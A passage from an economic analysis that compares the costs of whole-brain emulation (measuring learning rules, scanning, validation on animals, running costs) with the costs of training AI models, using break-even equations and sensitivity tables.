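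The larger uncertainty is how many measurements are needed. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each in ten chemical states, with ten patterns of input and after ten lengths of time. That makes 10^6 combinations, not counting repeats. If two more factors matter, such as a hormone and the type of neighbouring cell, and each needs ten values, the number rises to 10^8 and the cost rises from $100 million to as much as $10 billion. But if similar neurons follow similar rules, a statistical model could predict the results for most combinations from a small sample.

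Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain. They lack the usual inputs, hormones and sleep cycles, so even 10^8 precise measurements could produce rules that fail in an emulation.

Researchers could instead calculate the changes by simulating the molecules inside a synapse. In one published simulation, ten seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that receives signals, took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Lasting change takes minutes or hours and involves many more molecules, so the memo's estimate for one simulated measurement is 10,000 to a million hours on an H100, at a cost of $20,000 to $2 million. A simulation records every moment instead of only the last, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations. At present, they would still usually pay more for the same information.

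This route would also take a lot of computation. Assuming the speed of an H100's ordinary arithmetic units, 10,000 such simulations would take between 2.4 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 0.05 to 5 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The memo's own total is about four times higher. Better algorithms could reduce the computation needed, but researchers who grow real neurons always have to wait for them to mature.

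### Whether one set of rules fits everyone

Supporters of emulation can reply that these costs are paid only once, because people share the same learning mechanisms and differ mostly in their wiring. A $10 billion programme would add $100 million to the price of each emulation if it served a hundred people, and $10 million if it served a thousand.

Studies of animals give some support to the idea that individuality lies in the brain's wiring. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although the worms have the same types of neuron. Genetically identical flies can also differ in habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left.

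But genes affect the rules too. The memo gives the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and related signalling chemicals. Changing one of its amino acids measurably affects how people think, so some people would learn a little differently from the standard model. Correcting for this might mean growing neurons from each person's own cells and measuring them. At the memo's unit prices, a further 100,000 measurements would cost $3 to $10 million per person, which is small compared with the billions spent on the scan. Ten million measurements would cost $300 million to $1 billion.

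The reply therefore works fairly well for later emulations if most of the rules are common to everyone, but the first emulation would still cost just as much. Machine learning developers also pay to discover training methods, but they have already found some that work. Nobody has yet found a set of learning rules that works for a whole animal.

### Testing the model on animals

Builders could also test the parameters and rules on the animals they scan for practice. The memo assumes they would scan at least one complete mouse, probably several, and perhaps monkeys. Every serious failure could require another scan.

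Running the mouse emulations would be a minor expense. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse's brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would fit on about 25 H100s. These would cost $50 an hour, or about $36,000 for a month of simulated mouse life.

Deciding whether the emulation has succeeded is harder. The most developed test, ZAPBench, uses larval zebrafish. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. The test is useful for comparing models, but 30 seconds is too short to reveal mistakes in a model's rules for lasting changes in the brain. Other researchers propose an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal must behave like a real one when it explores, escapes from danger or learns a task. A model could pass that test even if its internal workings differ from those of the real brain,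 so Zanichelli and colleagues recommend combining tests of behaviour, neural activity and the response to stimulation.

Builders could test both memory and learning with trained mice. To test whether the scan and the fitting recovered what one animal knew, they might teach a mouse a maze before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers the route. To test the learning rules, they could teach the emulation a new maze and compare its progress with that of living mice. This second test would have to run for weeks of simulated time to detect a slow drift.

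Success with mice would not show that an emulation can reproduce abilities mice lack, such as language. The builders could check those by testing a person's skills and recording some of their brain activity before the scan, then comparing the emulation with the results. To test a human emulation for slow changes, they could run it for three months at human speed. At $40,000 an hour, this would cost about $86 million, and each revised set of learning rules would need another trial.

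## Which route is cheaper under which assumptions

We can now put the rough prices for scanning, fitting and running an emulation into the cost equation to estimate when copying a brain would cost less than training a machine. The results are our own arithmetic on published estimates, many of which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Computation alone

The simplest comparison ignores money. Suppose a machine needs a certain amount of computation for training and an emulation needs none. The emulation still uses computation whenever it runs, so it eventually uses as much as the training would have. The time this takes is

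training compute / emulation's FLOP/s

The estimate of $40,000 an hour for running an emulation assumes that event-driven updates and 16-bit numbers reduce the computation to about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Running time at 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s | Running time at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
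| 10^24 FLOP | Lifetime anchor, unadjusted | 19 days | 20 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 | 26 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | Lifetime anchor, adjusted | 530 years | 23 years |
| 10^41 FLOP | Evolution anchor | 5 × 10^15 years | 2 × 10^14 years |

A thousand copies of an emulation, each running at 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, would together use as much computation in less than ten days as Grok 4's training did.

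The lower rate makes emulation look slightly better than it should. It comes from counting each 16-bit operation as half an operation, because a chip can do twice as many of them per second. If we count them in full, the rate is about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the emulation reaches each total in half the time.

The builders also need computation before the emulation can run. Tracing the neurons by the cheaper method would take about as much computation as training Grok 4, or only 5 percent of 10^28 FLOP.

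Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain". Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. An emulation could run on 10^28 FLOP for 320,000 years at the low end of that range, but only a hundredth of a second at the high end.

An operation also costs more in an emulation than in training, because an emulation needs many chips just for their memory. A fair comparison therefore has to be in dollars rather than operations.

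### The break-even point

Let F_M be the cost of training the model and F_E the emulation's fixed cost, and let r_M and r_E be the costs of an hour's work from each. The cost equation then gives the break-even point, in hours, as

h = (F_M − F_E) / (r_E − r_M)

The numerator is the emulation's saving before the first hour of work, and the denominator is how much of that saving each hour uses up. Either can be negative, so there are four cases.

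| Emulation's fixed cost | Emulation's hourly cost | Sign of h | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Positive | Emulation up to h hours, then the model |
| Higher | Lower | Positive | The model up to h hours, then emulation |
| Lower | Lower | Negative | Always emulation |
| Higher | Higher | Negative | Always the model |

A negative h means that the two total costs are never equal after work begins. If the emulation costs more both before use and per hour, it is always the more expensive route, and the gap grows with every hour of work.

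### Three training requirements

If a training run achieves 40 percent of an H100's peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and the chip costs $2 an hour, a dollar buys

0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 / 2 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

An emulation running at 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s for $40,000 an hour gets only about a thirteenth as many operations for each dollar.

The assumed fixed cost of the emulation is $4 billion, which would pay only for the microscopes in the expansion-microscopy plan. The running cost is $40,000 an hour. A language model costs at most a few hundred dollars an hour to run, too little to change the results noticeably.

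| Training compute | Training cost | Emulation's saving before use | Emulation is cheaper for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $0.7 billion | None; it costs $3.3 billion more | No amount of work |
| 10^28 FLOP | $14 billion | $9.9 billion | About 250,000 hours |
| 10^41 FLOP | $1.4 × 10^23 | About $1.4 × 10^23 | About 3.5 × 10^18 hours |

If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP can do the work, emulation is never cheaper. Even if the scan were free, emulation would cost only $0.7 billion less upfront, and its higher running costs would cancel that saving after about 17,000 hours of work, roughly what nine people work in a year.

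If the training run takes 10^28 FLOP, the emulation is cheaper for about the first 250,000 hours of work, which is a year's work for 125 people. That could be enough for a company that wants a small expert team and would otherwise pay for the whole training run. But the work would be hard to do quickly, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the original size of xAI's Colossus, could run only five emulations at 20,000 chips each. Working day and night, they would take more than five and a half years to reach the break-even point.

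A widely used model would pass 250,000 hours of work almost at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models at the same time. One percent of the lower estimate, or 330,000 agents, would work 250,000 hours in about 45 minutes. Once a developer has trained such a model for other customers, a new customer pays only a share of the training cost.

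If training takes 10^41 FLOP, emulation is always cheaper in practice, because eight billion people working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 200,000 years to reach the break-even point.

But nobody could pay for that training run. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that spending on one run would not exceed 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion, which buys about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If training cost that much, emulation would be cheaper for the first 7.4 million hours of work, which is a year's work for 3,700 people. If training cost more, no developer would train the model, and a customer would choose between an emulation and a human worker.

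Emulation and machine learning have equal fixed costs when training takes about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly six times as much as Grok 4's training took. If the scan costs $100 billion, as it might with electron microscopes, the fixed costs are equal at about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. In either case, if training takes less than the break-even amount, an emulation that also costs more to run than the trained model can't be the cheaper route.

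The figure of 10^28 FLOP is also based on 2020 training methods. At the rate of improvement Cotra expected, the same result would take 1.25 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and cost $1.7 to $3.5 billion. The $4 billion scan alone would then cost more than the training, so emulation could not be the cheaper route.

### What the chips cost now

A price of $2 an hour was realistic at the start of 2026, but it is now low. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals were priced at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price for on-demand rental was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The gap between these two figures does not show a change in price, because they measure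 different things. By late November the rental price was $2.95 on another measure, in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Some customers pay much more. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

These increases hardly affect the break-even point, because they raise the costs of training and of running an emulation by the same proportion. At $3 an hour, 10^28 FLOP of training costs $21 billion and an hour of emulation costs $60,000, so the break-even point is 280,000 hours. At $4.50, it is about 300,000 hours. However expensive chips become, it can't exceed about 350,000 hours, which is the break-even point if the scan is free.

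A long fall in the price of computation would favor training over emulation. Cotra expected the price to halve about every two and a half years, which would make computation 256 times cheaper after twenty years. Training with 10^28 FLOP would then cost $54 million, and an hour of emulation would cost $156, less than the $200 allowed for a senior human worker. But unless microscopes also became cheaper, they would still cost $4 billion, and emulation could cost less than a trained model only if training took more than about 7 × 10^29 FLOP.

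The hourly price also applies only if someone can rent 20,000 chips for just the hours they need. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Very large clusters usually go to AI companies on contracts of four or five years. An employer who had to pay for the chips around the clock but used the emulation for only 2,000 hours a year would pay about $175,000 for each hour of work.

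### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from the case where training takes 10^28 FLOP and emulation is cheaper for about 250,000 hours. Each row changes only one input from that case.

| Input | Original value | New value | Emulation is cheaper for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan price | $4 billion | $2 billion | 300,000 hours |
| | | $10 billion | 97,000 hours |
| | | $100 billion | No amount of work |
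| Emulation's running cost | $40,000 an hour | $8,000 an hour | 1.2 million hours |
| | | $80,000 an hour | 120,000 hours |
| Training requirement | 10^28 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 74,000 hours |
| | | 10^29 FLOP | 3.4 million hours |
| Developer's experiments | None | Ten times the final run | 3.7 million hours |
| People scanned | One | Three | 47,000 hours |
| | | Four | No amount of work |

**Scan price.** The $4 billion scan price is too low even if the improved expansion microscope works as planned. Tracing, laboratory staff and a year's storage would add $0.9 to $5.4 billion, which reduces the break-even point to between 110,000 and 225,000 hours. If people also had to do 5 percent of the proofreading that PATHFINDER leaves to them, the extra $9 billion would eliminate the remaining saving.

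**Running cost.** Halving the emulation's running cost doubles the break-even point, but the model still becomes cheaper eventually. The emulation could be cheaper at every amount of work only if it cost less per hour than the model. Suppose engineers could run it with as little computing power as Carlsmith's functional estimate, for $30 an hour, while the model cost $100. Emulation would always be cheaper if training the model took 10^28 FLOP. If training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the model would be cheaper at first, but the emulation would save $70 an hour and make up its $3.3 billion disadvantage after about 47 million hours.

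The training requirement is the most important input because its plausible values vary so widely. Raising it from 3 × 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP changes the answer from no advantage to 3.4 million hours.

Replacing old models has a similar effect. If a developer had to repeat a $14 billion training run every year to keep its model up to date, each new run would add about 350,000 hours to the break-even point. This assumes that the emulation stays up to date by learning as it works, since a frozen emulation would go out of date too.

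**Experiments.** Including the cost of experiments can reverse the result for a model the size of Grok 4. If the developer spends ten times as much on experiments as on the final run, the total rises from $0.7 billion to $7.6 billion, and emulation is cheaper for 91,000 hours. OpenAI's projected spending of $9 billion on research computing in 2025 would give 125,000 hours, though that money covered work on many models.

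Emulation also needs experiments, which the $4 billion doesn't include. Measuring the rules by which synapses change might cost between $100 million and $10 billion. If that cost $5 billion, the emulation's fixed cost would be $9 billion, more than the $7.6 billion for the model and its experiments.

**Number of people scanned.** An employer who wants human experts in several fields needs a scan for each. At $4 billion each, three scans leave less than $2 billion of the original saving, so a fourth would erase it. If the same microscopes could scan every brain, each scan after the first would cost only $2 billion, and the employer could scan five people and still save money.

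### When an hour of work is not equal

All these results treat an hour of the emulation's work as worth the same as an hour of the model's. To relax this, let q be the number of hours the model needs to match one hour of the emulation's work. Each hour of emulation then saves q × r_M on the model, so the break-even point in emulation hours is

h = (F_M − F_E) / (r_E − q × r_M)

Suppose the model costs $100 an hour and training takes 10^28 FLOP. Let q be the number of hours the model needs to match one hour of emulation. At q = 10, the break-even point is still only about 254,000 hours of emulation, because ten hours of the model cost $1,000, while an hour of emulation costs about $40,000. At q = 200, the break-even point roughly doubles, to 494,000 hours. Above q = 400, an hour of emulation costs less than the model time it replaces, so emulation is cheaper for any number of hours. That threshold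 falls to q = 200 if the model costs $200 an hour and rises to q = 2,500 if it costs $16.

A large enough q can also make emulation cheaper when training takes only 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At q = 1,000 and $100 an hour for the model, each hour of emulation costs $40,000 and replaces $100,000 of the model's time. That saving of $60,000 an hour covers the extra $3.3 billion after about 55,000 hours.

Such values of q are most plausible where the model usually fails. If it produced a sound legal argument once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt took as long as the emulation needed to write a sound one, q would be about 1,000. Someone would also have to read the attempts to find the sound one, which could easily cost more than running the model. If the model can't do the work at all, q has no meaningful value, and the comparison should instead use the higher cost of training a model that can.

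The model could also do more work per hour than the emulation. If the emulation does only a tenth as much, it still keeps its advantage for about 250,000 hours, but in that time it does only as much work as the model does in 25,000 hours.
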